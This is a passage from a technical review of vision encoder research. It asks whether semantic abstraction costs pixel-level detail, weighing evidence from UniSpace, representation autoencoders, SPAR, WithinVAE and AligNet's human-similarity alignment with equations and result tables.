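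$$I(A;C\mid Z) = H(A\mid Z) - H(A\mid Z,C) > 0,$$

so knowing the class reduces the uncertainty about the alteration. It is easier to say that a photograph is upside down if you recognise the dog in it. A network trained to predict the rotation therefore benefits from learning about dogs.

This works only for some alterations. In an extreme case they construct, the alteration sits in its own separate part of the input, and an encoder can copy it out perfectly while learning nothing about the image. They also trained small networks on CIFAR-10, each to predict one of seven alterations, and tested how well a linear probe could read the object's class. The probe's accuracy exceeded 60% for networks trained on rotations or vertical flips, while the other five alterations gave little improvement over an untrained network's 34%. One of the five was greyscale, which the network learned to detect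 almost perfectly, presumably because that takes no knowledge of objects. In a further experiment, adding a classification objective made rotation prediction slightly more accurate, and training the network to hide the class reduced its accuracy by more. So for rotation at least, the abstract feature and the low-level one support each other.

Researchers disagree about where in the network to train for invariance and where to train for equivariance. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) says that earlier methods commonly imposed both objectives on the final representation. It trains the final layer for invariance and applies a mild equivariance objective to the middle layers, which still have a spatial layout. *seq-JEPA* (2025) builds two separate representations within one model and reports that it matches or beats specialised methods at both kinds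 of task. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) argues that fully separate projection heads are wasteful because both end up learning the same things. For instance, knowing what an object is helps a model infer which side of it is lit.

### A random input projection

Equivariant training preserves the properties that a designer chooses to track. *UniSpace* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Meituan, instead tested pixel detail as a whole. It first reports that classification accuracy rises with depth, from 0.93% to 81.29%, while PSNR falls, a pattern that Tong and colleagues also found in SigLIP 2.

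The layers may be unable to carry pixel detail that far, or they may be able to but suppress it when the image arrives in the form they were trained on. To test which, Yan and colleagues replaced SigLIP 2's patch embedding, the learned matrix that turns each patch's colour values into a vector, with a random matrix. They kept every transformer layer frozen and trained identical decoders on the tokens at different depths.

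Just after the patch embedding, the two versions were about equally easy to decode, at 39.29 dB with the trained matrix and 39.68 dB with the random one. After the last layer, the original scored 20.96 dB and the version with the random matrix scored 24.66 dB. This 3.70 dB gap means the version with the random matrix had less than half the squared error, even though the layers were identical.

Yan and colleagues' explanation relies on each layer adding its output to what the token already holds. Later layers learned to turn the patterns from the trained patch embedding into abstract features, and in doing so they suppress variation that doesn't matter for meaning. Patterns from the random matrix trigger less of this processing, so more of the original signal survives alongside what the layers add.

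The result shows that these layers can deliver more than about 21 dB of detail with some inputs, but not that they can do so while also producing good abstract features. The random matrix destroys those features, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who thinks the tradeoff is unavoidable could say they would expect detail to improve when abstraction is lost. Most of the loss also remained, with PSNR falling by 15.0 dB through the layers with the random matrix, compared with 18.3 dB with the trained one.

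### How UniSpace adds the detail back

UniSpace's remedy is to send the image through the frozen layers in two forms. Let $I$ be the image, $F$ the frozen layers and $P_s$ the original patch embedding. The usual semantic tokens are

$$T_s = F(P_s(I)).$$

Yan and colleagues add a second patch embedding, $P_r$, which starts as a copy of the first. It feeds the same frozen layers and produces a second set of tokens,

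$$T_r = F(P_r(I)).$$

A learned matrix $W_r$ compresses each of these from 768 numbers to 128, and the system appends the result to the semantic token for the same patch:

$$T_u = [\,T_s,\; W_r T_r\,].$$

Each combined token therefore has 896 numbers. A decoder rebuilds the image from the combined tokens, and training adjusts only $P_r$, $W_r$ and the decoder. Since $P_s$ and $F$ never change, the first 768 numbers are exactly what the original encoder produces.

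The reconstructions reached 30.84 dB with DINOv2 as the encoder, compared with 18.86 dB for a decoder that used only DINOv2's ordinary features. The SigLIP 2 version reached 29.64 dB, and a version based on the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models reached 30.16 dB.

This is better evidence than the random matrix because it shows that the frozen layers can carry around 30 dB of detail if the input is prepared for it. However, the second pass doesn't have to produce abstract features, so no single pass has to produce both abstract and low-level features.

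Yan and colleagues also connected the combined tokens to a language model and tested it on seven measures of image understanding. The average score rose from 63.39 to 64.37 for SigLIP 2 and from 68.29 to 68.94 for the Qwen encoder. These gains came mostly from two scores on a single benchmark, MME. Four of the seven scores for the Qwen encoder fell, by between 0.1 and 1.6 points. A large drop would have been surprising, because the language model could still use the original semantic tokens, but the results show that the extra detail did little harm to image understanding.

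### Decoding images from a semantic encoder

The 18.86 dB baseline is a representation autoencoder (RAE), a design that Boyang Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. Training an image generator usually takes two stages. First, an autoencoder learns to compress images into vectors with an encoder and rebuild them with a decoder. Then a second network, the generator, learns to produce new vectors, which the decoder turns into images. The autoencoder is traditionally a variational autoencoder (VAE), trained mainly to reproduce pixels. An RAE instead uses a frozen semantic encoder such as DINOv2 and trains only the decoder.

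Generators learn much faster from semantic features, but images decoded from those features are less faithful to the originals, with smeared textures and shifted colours. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) attributes this to the encoder's training, which prepared it for high-level tasks, so its features lack much of the low-level information that the decoder needs.

Several groups have tried to fix this while keeping the semantic features. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, make the smallest change. Instead of using only the last layer's tokens, their RAEv2 adds up the tokens from the last $K$ layers:

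$$x = \sum_{\ell = L-K+1}^{L} z_\ell,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $z_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. This adds no learned parameters to the encoder and leaves the tokens the same size, but greatly improves reconstruction, since the earlier layers hold finer spatial detail.

*DecQ* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also takes detail from the encoder's inner layers. It adds eight learned vectors, called queries, which collect information from the patch tokens at four depths. Information flows only from the tokens to the queries, so the semantic features stay unchanged. The decoder receives both the semantic features and the queries. With 3.9% more computation, PSNR rises from 19.13 dB to 22.76 dB. The recovered detail was therefore already present inside the frozen encoder, and it became hard to recover, or disappeared, only in the later layers.

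*Twins* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gets the detail from a separate VAE, taken from the FLUX.2 image generator, rather than from the semantic encoder, SigLIP 2. It joins the two outputs patch by patch, so each combined token has 768 numbers from SigLIP 2 and 128 from the VAE.

| System | Semantic encoder | Source of extra detail | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | DINOv2-B | none | 18.8–19.1 |
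| RAEv2 | DINOv3-L | sum of the last seven layers | 22.57 |
| DecQ | DINOv2-B | eight queries into the inner layers | 22.76 |
| UniSpace | DINOv2-B | second patch embedding, 128 numbers per token | 30.84 |
| Twins | SigLIP 2 | separate VAE, 128 numbers per token | 31.46 |

All of these scores come from ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, but the set-ups differ in other ways. RAEv2 uses a larger and newer encoder than the others, and the groups trained their decoders differently. Even the baseline's score varies by 0.3 dB between papers. The difference between RAEv2 and DecQ is smaller than that, so it means little. UniSpace scores about 8 dB higher than both, which is far too much for such variation to explain.

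Twins has the best score but provides the least evidence about the training recipe. It shows that a semantic encoder and a pixel encoder can work together, which was not in dispute. DecQ and RAEv2 are more informative because all their information about the image comes through the semantic encoder. They show that a frozen semantic encoder computes more detail than is available from its last layer.

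Unified image tokenizers, a related group of systems, use one set of tokens both to interpret images and to generate them. Guo, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *WinTok*, first tested how poorly specialised encoders perform on each other's tasks. SigLIP 2 classified 81.7% of ImageNet images correctly, while WeTok, an encoder built for reconstruction, managed only 18.3%. Their system starts from SigLIP 2 and adds 256 learned tokens to the usual patch tokens. The added tokens learn to capture meaning from a frozen semantic encoder, while the patch tokens learn to reconstruct the image. WinTok reaches 82.0% accuracy and a PSNR of 24.23 dB. Its patch tokens pass through a codebook with a limited number of entries, which restricts how much detail they can keep, so its PSNR is not directly comparable with the scores in the table.

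### The cost to generators

Extra detail can cause problems at the next stage, when a generator has to learn to produce the features. Researchers measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their overall statistics with those of real images. A lower FID is better.

The DecQ paper tests three other ways of adding detail to DINOv2, training the same small generator on each: fine-tuning the encoder on reconstruction, fine-tuning it with a penalty for drifting from its original features, and appending extra channels of detail. All three improved reconstruction but made generation worse. Yan and colleagues found the same when they left UniSpace's detail tokens uncompressed, at 768 numbers instead of 128. Reconstruction PSNR rose from 29.79 dB to 33.61 dB, but generation FID after 40 passes through the data worsened from 6.92 to 11.07. *Rethinking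 the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing the number of layers summed in RAEv2 improves either reconstruction or generation at the expense of the other.

Gong and colleagues found that their generator learned the SigLIP 2 part of each token well but the VAE part poorly. To explain this, they estimated that within a single class of images, SigLIP 2's 768 numbers vary along only about 15 dimensions, while the VAE's 128 numbers vary along about 35. An image's class also predicts SigLIP 2's semantic features much better than the VAE's pixel detail. A generator trained to reduce its average error therefore makes quick progress on the SigLIP 2 part and little on the VAE part. Giving more weight to large errors in the VAE part reduced the imbalance.

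The tokens in these systems contain both abstract and low-level information, so the problem is real but lies in predicting the tokens, not in a loss of abstract features. It also doesn't occur in every system, since DecQ improved both generation and reconstruction. Huang and colleagues used much higher compression, with one token for each 32-by-32 block of pixels, and at that level semantic features alone gave a reconstruction quality of only about 15 dB. After equal training, their generator reached an FID (lower is better) of 4.27 on combined semantic and pixel features, compared with 7.15 on semantic features alone and 11.04 on pixel features alone.

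### What happens when one stream is missing

The systems described so far mostly protect the semantic features by freezing them. *SPAR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the semantic encoder. The encoder's output goes into two streams. The semantic stream is a light network that changes the features as little as possible, while the pixel stream has six transformer layers and learns to recover detail. The model then merges the two streams into one compact code for the decoder.

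Training proceeds in three stages. The encoder and decoder are frozen at first while the streams learn, and then the decoder joins in. In the last stage the encoder trains too, at a tenth of the normal learning rate and with a penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \lVert f - f' \rVert^2$$

that keeps its features $f$ close to the features $f'$ of a frozen copy of the original. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. They measured image understanding by putting the retrained encoder back into the model it came from, InternVL3, and running MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images.

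| Version | PSNR (dB) | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26.65 | 73.0 |
| Without the pixel stream | 24.62 | 72.6 |
| Without the semantic stream | 25.28 | 18.4 |
| Encoder frozen throughout | 16.26 | 72.6 |

Removing the pixel stream lowered reconstruction quality by 2.03 dB and hardly affected understanding. When the semantic stream was removed, understanding collapsed, which Li and colleagues attribute to reconstruction training overwriting the encoder's abstract features. Their diagram links the penalty $\mathcal{L}_s$ to the semantic stream, so removing the stream may have removed the penalty too, and the ablation doesn't show which of the two was protecting the features.

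The collapse shows that training for detail can destroy abstract features if nothing protects them. But the two don't seem to simply trade off, because the version without the semantic stream was also worse at reconstruction. If abstract features had been using capacity that detail needed, removing the stream that protected them should have raised PSNR.

The comparison between the full system and the frozen encoder matters more for the recipe view. Both streams read only the encoder's output, so all the detail in the reconstruction must have passed through it. Retraining raised PSNR by more than 10 dB without widening that output, and the MMBench score didn't fall. The original encoder evidently had room for far more detail than its training led it to keep. MMBench is fairly coarse, though, and a more sensitive test might still show that some abstract feature had degraded.

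### Do the fixes only pay for the tradeoff?

Most of these fixes add something to the representation or the system around it. UniSpace makes each token a sixth wider and runs the frozen layers twice. DecQ adds queries, WinTok adds 256 tokens, and Twins adds an encoder. A sceptic can reply that the tradeoff still exists and that these methods get around it by adding capacity or computation.

This objection is serious because UniSpace's 128 extra numbers per token could supply nearly all of its detail, with the 768 semantic numbers contributing almost nothing. A 16-by-16 patch has 768 colour values, so there is one extra number for every six values. Twins takes 128 numbers per token from an ordinary pixel encoder and scores 31.46 dB.

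A fair comparison would fix the number of tokens, their width and precision, the encoder and decoder, the data and the total training compute, and vary only the balance between the semantic and reconstruction objectives. If every gain in abstract accuracy then came with a lower PSNR, even with the best known training methods, that would be strong evidence of a real trade-off at that size. If the trade-off became milder when the experiment was repeated with wider tokens, limited capacity would be the likely cause, as rate theory predicts. If one recipe matched the best specialised models on both measures without any extra width, the old recipes would have caused the loss of detail.

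None of these groups ran that whole experiment, but some of their comparisons hold the width constant. EquiMod and the method of Lee and colleagues both discard their extra networks after training, so the encoder that kept more detail was no wider than the one that kept less, and object recognition usually improved slightly. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) splits each fixed-width token into an invariant part and an equivariant part and varies their relative sizes. SPAR's retrained encoder is as wide as the original. In all of these cases the new recipe needed more training computation, so only the width was equal.

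Yan and colleagues report another suggestive result from a side experiment. They trained a small network to merge the outputs of a semantic encoder and a reconstruction encoder into a single token, with no separate channels for detail. It scored 78.53% on classification without task-specific training, compared with 79.10% for the original semantic encoder, and reconstructed images at 33.83 dB. About 95% of the variation in the merged tokens came from the semantic side, so the detail seems to have needed only a small share of the signal. However, they don't give the merged token's width, and the system needed two encoders to produce the token.

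It is also unclear how much of a token's width a given objective uses. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) compared a frozen DINOv2 encoder with one fine-tuned to reconstruct images. The fine-tuned features spread over a significantly smaller share of the available dimensions. The encoder evidently didn't need to use more dimensions to store more pixel detail, which is consistent with spare capacity. But the result could also mean that fine-tuning displaced some of the abstract features.

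Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to an equal-budget test in *WithinVAE*. Their autoencoder compresses an image's 196,608 colour values into 256 tokens of 32 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total. According to the argument from limited bits, the conflict should be sharpest under tight budgets like this one. They trained one version only to reconstruct images. Another version, with the same architecture and code size, also learned to match the features that a slowly updated copy of itself produced from a different view of the image. They used no pretrained semantic encoder.

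With the added objectives, a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet classes rose from 66.8% to 71.9%, and reconstruction also improved. About one point of the accuracy gain came from a separate change, hiding some of the tokens from the decoder during training. The second version also used more computation because the copy had to process every image too.

With so few numbers per image, a semantic objective improved both abstract and low-level performance. But neither version came close to the best encoders at the abstract level. In Singh and colleagues' tests, a linear probe on DINOv2 reached 83.9% accuracy, although DINOv2 uses many more numbers per image. Like the invented model C in the first section, a model that is mediocre on both measures can improve on both without reaching any limit. A harder test would be to raise the 8,192-number code to DINOv2's accuracy and see whether it could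 still reconstruct images at 22.7 dB.

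## The case that human-like abstraction improves robustness too

If better training recipes can keep detail alongside abstract features, the right abstract features might also make a model more reliable. In one network trained on class labels, photographs of lizards sit close to some plants and fruits because they share a texture, colour or background. A classifier that learns "animal" from one lizard will therefore tend to include some plants and fruits. If the network instead placed lizards near other animals, as people do, the classifier would generalise better from the same example.

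The lizard comes from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), which provides the main evidence for this view. The paper's method, AligNet, retrains an encoder so that the similarities between its vectors match people's similarity judgments. Researchers call the result a human-aligned representation, a term unrelated to whether an AI system has the right goals.

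### How AligNet works

The human data come from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three objects and picked the odd one out, which implies that the other two seemed most alike. People often disagree, so even an ideal model could predict only about 67% of the choices.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two encoders directly on these judgments, the encoders' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from a single example per class nearly always fell below its starting level. The researchers therefore used the judgments to build a teacher model that could label far more images.

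The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, with a learned linear map on top. If $x_i$ is the encoder's vector for image $i$, the map and the resulting similarities are

$$x'_i = Wx_i + b, \qquad S'_{ij} = x_i'^\top x'_j.$$

For three images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the teacher's probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair is

$$q'_{ij} = \frac{e^{S'_{ij}}}{e^{S'_{ij}} + e^{S'_{ik}} + e^{S'_{jk}}}.$$

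Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that these probabilities match human ones. A separate statistical model estimates from THINGS how divided people would be over each triplet, so the teacher's probabilities are more evenly spread where people disagree. Fitting the map raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.24% to 61.7%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues next chose images for the teacher to label. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters by their position in the teacher's space, then drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Random triplets, which nearly always contain three unrelated things, gave consistently worse results.

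The labels are soft, meaning they record the probabilities of all three pairs, not just which pair won. Suppose the teacher gives a dog and a fish a similarity of 2 and gives each of them a similarity of 0 to a lawnmower. The label is then about 79% for dog and fish and about 11% for each of the other two pairs, so it also gives the encoder information about how clear-cut the choice is.

Finally, the student, which is the encoder to be improved, trains on these labels. Its objective is

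$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}(q'_s \,\Vert\, q_s) + \lambda\lVert \theta^* - \theta\rVert^2,$$

where $q'_s$ and $q_s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for triplet $s$, $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The second term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta^*$, in order to preserve the fine distinctions it already makes.

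### Judgments at three levels

THINGS mostly compares very different objects, so Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset, Levels, from 473 people. Coarse-grained triplets show images from three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

The appendix to an earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), lists the scores below, before and after AligNet, for five encoders of the same size. Each score is the percentage of triplets on which the encoder picked the same odd one out as most people did. ViT-B learned from class labels and CapPa from writing captions, and DINOv1 is the predecessor of DINOv2.

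| Encoder | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.10 → 67.72 | 46.04 → 60.02 | 88.73 → 93.99 |
| CapPa | 42.99 → 66.06 | 49.36 → 60.21 | 70.37 → 93.09 |
| DINOv1 | 52.44 → 65.70 | 62.92 → 62.92 | 90.09 → 94.03 |
| DINOv2 | 57.38 → 68.56 | 57.72 → 62.24 | 89.74 → 93.45 |
| SigLIP | 46.88 → 68.47 | 53.44 → 60.94 | 81.96 → 93.75 |
| One person | 61.92 | 65.92 | 89.21 |

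The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others who saw the same triplet. Several retrained encoders score higher, but this doesn't make them better judges than people, because an encoder that reproduces the average opinion will agree with the majority more often than a typical individual does.

Coarse judgments improved most, as expected, and no encoder got worse at fine ones, which supports the hopeful view. By contrast, in Nurisso and colleagues' experiment with birds, putting more weight on coarse relations made a network worse at identifying species. The fine-grained gains surprised Muttenthaler and colleagues, because the THINGS judgments contain only coarse information. They hypothesize that the human coarse structure combines well with the fine structure the teacher already had.

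Some of the gain comes from the teacher alone. Training ViT-B on a teacher without the human map still raised its fine-grained score from 46.04% to 57.04%, most of the way to the 60.02% it reached with the human-aligned teacher. But for DINOv2, the teacher without the human map lowered the score from 57.72% to 55.31%, while the human-aligned one raised it to 62.24%. An encoder that starts out strong seems to need the human data to benefit.

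"Fine-grained" is also relative here. Someone comparing three dogs may consider breed, pose or colour, and Levels doesn't separate these. An encoder could match such judgments well without preserving the exact colour of the lawn in the image.

### Changing the global structure and keeping the local one

The fine-grained scores held up partly because the method protects them. A simpler approach fits a linear map to each encoder's features without retraining the encoder. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that such a map substantially increases agreement with people, including on images and tasks outside its training data. On Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues' version of the map raised coarse agreement in all seven encoders they tested but lowered fine agreement in five. DINOv2 went from 57.38% to 66.09% on coarse triplets and from 57.72% to 55.72% on fine ones.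 ViT-S, a small network trained on class labels, gained about 6 points on coarse triplets and lost about 8 on fine ones.

This tradeoff is between two levels of similarity judgment, not between abstraction and pixel detail. It also depends on the training method, since AligNet used the same human judgments and improved both scores in six of the seven encoders.

gLocal, a method from 2023, tackles the problem within the linear map itself. A map trained only to predict human choices can rearrange the space so much that images lose their nearest neighbours, which harms other tasks. gLocal therefore minimises a weighted sum,

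$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}.$$

The global term is the error in predicting human odd-one-out choices. The local term uses a separate set of images. It converts each image's similarities to the others into probabilities, with most of the weight on its nearest neighbours, and penalises any difference between the probabilities before and after applying the map. The whole group of dogs can then move towards the fish, provided each dog keeps roughly the same dogs around it.

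According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), gLocal maintains or slightly improves performance on other tasks, whereas naive transformations reduce it. However, gLocal agrees slightly less well with people than the map that doesn't protect local structure.

AligNet's teacher has a cheaper safeguard, a penalty

$$\lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w} I\rVert_F^2,$$

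where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. Multiplying every vector by the same number stretches all distances equally and leaves every image's neighbours in place, so the penalty favours maps that are close to doing only that.

Both safeguards protect only the neighbours an encoder already has. If a semantic encoder places dogs together regardless of the lawn's colour, preserving its local structure will not recover information about that colour.

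### Which kinds of robustness improved

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four encoders on ten image datasets, training a linear classifier on a single labelled example per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases and fell slightly in the other eight. The largest gain was on a dataset of pet breeds, where DINOv2's accuracy became 2.7 times as high. The paper presents the scores in a scatter plot and does not discuss whether the eight losses fell on tasks that need low-level detail, such as recognising textures.

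Every encoder improved on BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks for distribution shift. Each benchmark trains a classifier on some members of a broad category and tests it on others. For instance, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles. This is close to what AligNet trains directly, since AligNet moves the representations of members of a broad category closer together. The BREEDS results are therefore better evidence that the abstract features improved than that the improvement spread to other levels.

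ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easy, offers a less direct test. Accuracy rose for every encoder in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Nobody has altered the photographs' pixels to fool a network, so they don't measure adversarial robustness, even though they are often called adversarial. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared AligNet with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, but they again tested on natural and corrupted images without attacks.

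The gains on corrupted images were smaller. On ImageNet-C, which adds damage such as noise and blur, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average, compared with 5.6 points on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, which contains sketches, sculptures and other renditions, it rose by 1.4 points. The SigLIP encoders got slightly worse on both. For the newer SigLIP 2, the effect across the out-of-distribution tests was negligible or harmful, although SigLIP 2 improved in most tests of one-shot learning and distribution shift.

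Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that their method gives encoders clearer concepts but doesn't fix errors caused by corruption or artistic style. This narrows the case that abstraction improves robustness, since better abstract features helped with recognising unusual members of a category but helped much less when the difficulty was in the pixels.

The gains also grew with the size of the network. With ten examples per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S (22 million parameters), 6.3 points for ViT-B (87 million) and 8.3 points for ViT-L (305 million). Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that extra capacity makes it easier to add the coarse structure to what a network already represents. That fits the argument from limited capacity, although these tests measured classification, not retained detail.

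### How much of the benefit comes from people?

In AligNet, the student learns from a larger and often better encoder, trains on carefully chosen triplets of ImageNet photographs, and receives labels shaped by human judgments. Any of these differences from ordinary training might improve its accuracy.

To isolate the effect of the human map, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without it and called the result UnAligNet. UnAligNet produced most of the improvement in one-shot classification. The human-aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of encoder and dataset, an advantage that was statistically significant but much smaller than the gain over the original encoders. This comparison doesn't cover ImageNet-A or BREEDS.

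For BREEDS, other evidence suggests that the human data mattered more. The SigLIP model behind the teacher also improved after training on AligNet's labels, and it is unlikely to have learned that from its own unadjusted features. A ViT-B trained from random weights on AligNet's labels alone did about as well as the pretrained encoders on two of the four benchmarks. On ImageNet, however, the same network reached only about 27% accuracy from one example per class, compared with 56% for a SigLIP encoder of the same size. Human-like similarity is apparently enough for sorting things into broad categories, but an encoder gets most of what it needs to distinguish a thousand classes from pretraining.

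### The check on low-level similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested one kind of low-level perception using BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues' collection of human judgments about image patches. One part of BAPPS covers distortions such as noise and blur, and the other covers the output of image-processing algorithms such as deblurring and colourisation.

The changes were tiny, with no score moving by more than 1.8 points across five encoders and six categories of patch. ViT-B, CapPa and SigLIP improved slightly but significantly on both the distortions and the algorithms. DINOv1 got significantly worse on the distortions and better on the algorithms, and DINOv2 did not change significantly on either.

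These scores come from the first five of the encoders' twelve layers. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose five to match the five convolutional layers that Zhang and colleagues had used. But AlexNet, one of the networks in that earlier study, has only five convolutional layers, whereas five layers are less than half of ViT-B. AligNet's objective applies to the final representation, and in a separate analysis of ViT-B, its effect on the distances between images grew with depth, so the BAPPS test used the layers that the method had changed least.

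Muttenthaler and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the small effects. The other is that similarity between distorted patches differs from the semantic similarity they were training. They call the results "overall promising" because the method doesn't seem to dramatically harm other perceptual judgments and may slightly help most encoders. That is a fair reading for the early layers, but the results provide little evidence about the final features, which most later systems use.

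Another of their experiments hints at what happens there. They picked 200 pairs of same-category images on which the ViT-B versions of AligNet and UnAligNet disagreed most. UnAligNet seemed to separate the images by superficial features, such as colour versus black and white, pixelation, or style, while AligNet placed them close together. The researchers then asked 49 people to rate how similar the content of each pair was, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnAligNet's, the latter not significantly different from zero.

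For Muttenthaler and colleagues this is a success, since they wanted similarity to follow meaning. It also means that differences in colour and style affect distances in the final representation less than in UnAligNet's. After AligNet, a noticeably larger share of the variation between images lay along the first 5 to 15 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Low-level detail may then account for less of the variation, like the third number in the code for coloured shapes when $k$ is small. A probe could still read that detail if the noise is low enough.

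A simple, direct test would be to run BAPPS on the last layer before and after AligNet training, train linear probes there for colour and position, and compare the PSNR of images decoded from the patch tokens. If all three measures held steady while the coarse scores rose, AligNet would be strong evidence that abstraction can improve without a loss of detail.

### Training on judgments about appearance

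Other researchers use human judgments that concern appearance more than category. In NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets, people saw a reference image and chose which of two synthetic variations looked more like it. The variations have broadly the same content, so the choice depends on things like layout, pose and colour. This kind of similarity is often called mid-level because it concerns more than pixel distortions but less than categories. In 2023, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned vision models on these judgments to produce DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look.

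Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether encoders trained this way are also better at other tasks. The encoders improved at counting objects, segmenting images and finding other pictures of a specific object, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the same work found gains in retrieval but possible harm to classification.

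This is nearly the reverse of AligNet's pattern of results. Coarse judgments about categories improved classification from few examples, while judgments about appearance helped with counting and segmentation, which require an encoder to keep track of where things are. Human judgments therefore strengthen whichever distinctions people were attending to, so their effect on an encoder varies. A dataset that rewards sensitivity to pose may even make it harder for the encoder to treat two poses as the same object.

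Benefits also seem to depend on which objects the judgments cover. *Beginning with You* (2025) trained an encoder on NIGHTS before matching images to captions, rather than after. Its gains were largest on benchmarks whose objects overlapped with those in NIGHTS. Similarly, AligNet's agreement with an older set of human ratings improved within the animal and car categories, but not noticeably within fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If encoders were learning human-like abstraction as a general skill, coverage should matter less.

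Better classification doesn't automatically make a network see more like a person. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger image changes during training tended to raise accuracy but lower agreement with human judgments of image distortions. This doesn't contradict the AligNet results, because it concerns low-level similarity and none of those choices involved training on human judgments. But it does mean that perceptual fidelity has to be tested separately from accuracy.

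### Measuring coarse and fine similarity separately

Colin and colleagues studied another possible benefit of human-like abstraction, which is whether people can understand a model's features. They took six existing encoders, split their representations into simpler components, and showed people examples of what activated each component. Participants then clicked where they thought the component would respond in a new image or described the component in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

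Colin and colleagues also measured how well each encoder matched human similarity judgments, treating coarse and fine judgments separately. Agreement with the coarse judgments in THINGS correlated at 0.84 with how accurately people located the components. For the coarse judgments in Levels, the correlation was 0.71, which was not statistically significant with only six encoders. Agreement with fine judgments did not correlate significantly with people's accuracy (−0.41 for NIGHTS and 0.20 for the fine judgments in Levels). The researchers conclude that interpretability depends more on how a representation organises broad categories than on its perceptual fidelity.

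So coarse similarity can bring a benefit that fine similarity doesn't, and a single score for "human alignment" would hide the difference. However, understandable features aren't necessarily robust, and a comparison of six ready-made encoders can't show that coarse alignment caused the benefit. How concentrated a component's activity was within an image predicted interpretability even better, with a correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties may vary together.

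Their finding also fits poorly with the Levels scores. The two studies have four types of encoder in common: ViT-S, ViT-B, SigLIP and DINOv2. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, before any retraining, ViT-B had the lowest coarse agreement of the four and DINOv2 the highest. In Colin and colleagues' clicking task, ViT-B's components were the easiest to locate and DINOv2's the hardest. If both studies had ranked the encoders alike on coarse agreement, it could not have correlated strongly and positively with interpretability. The label-trained networks came from different training runs, and the studies may have computed similarity differently, so an encoder's coarse alignment seems to depend heavily on such details.

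## Is the detail lost, or present but unread?

Low-level detail is harder to recover from the later layers of a semantic encoder, but it is less clear whether the detail is lost there or present but unread. If abstract features use capacity that the detail needs, the late layers should lack the detail, and no readout will recover it. If the training recipe is the cause, the detail may still be present in a form that the usual probes and language models don't read, or a modest change in training may be enough to preserve it through to the output.

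### SigLIP 2 from the first layer to the last

Tong and colleagues argue that the detail is lost. They froze SigLIP 2 and trained a linear classifier at each layer to name the object in ImageNet photographs. They also trained a decoder on 3 million images to rebuild pictures from the features. Classification accuracy rose steadily to 86.3% at the last layer, while the PSNR of the rebuilt pictures fell by almost 9 dB. They call this a "fundamental trade-off" because the deeper layers seem to discard fine spatial information as they build up abstract features.

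They ask for future encoders that better balance abstract features and low-level detail within a single representation, so they probably don't mean that the tradeoff applies to every possible encoder. Their concern was partly practical, because their image generator learns from SigLIP 2's last layer, where PSNR is lowest, and feeding it several layers would complicate the system.

The curves show that the two measures move in opposite directions, but not that one causes the other. All the layers come from the same trained network, so the experiment did not vary how abstract the features had to become.

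PSNR also depends on the set-up. Yan and colleagues, using another version of SigLIP 2, measured a score just after the patch embedding that was about 10 dB higher than Tong and colleagues' at their earliest layer, though these starting points may not match exactly. Both groups ended near 21 dB. A better-trained decoder would probably score higher too, but that could be because it reads the features more fully or only because it has learned more about what photographs usually look like.

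### Tracking peaks early and depth later

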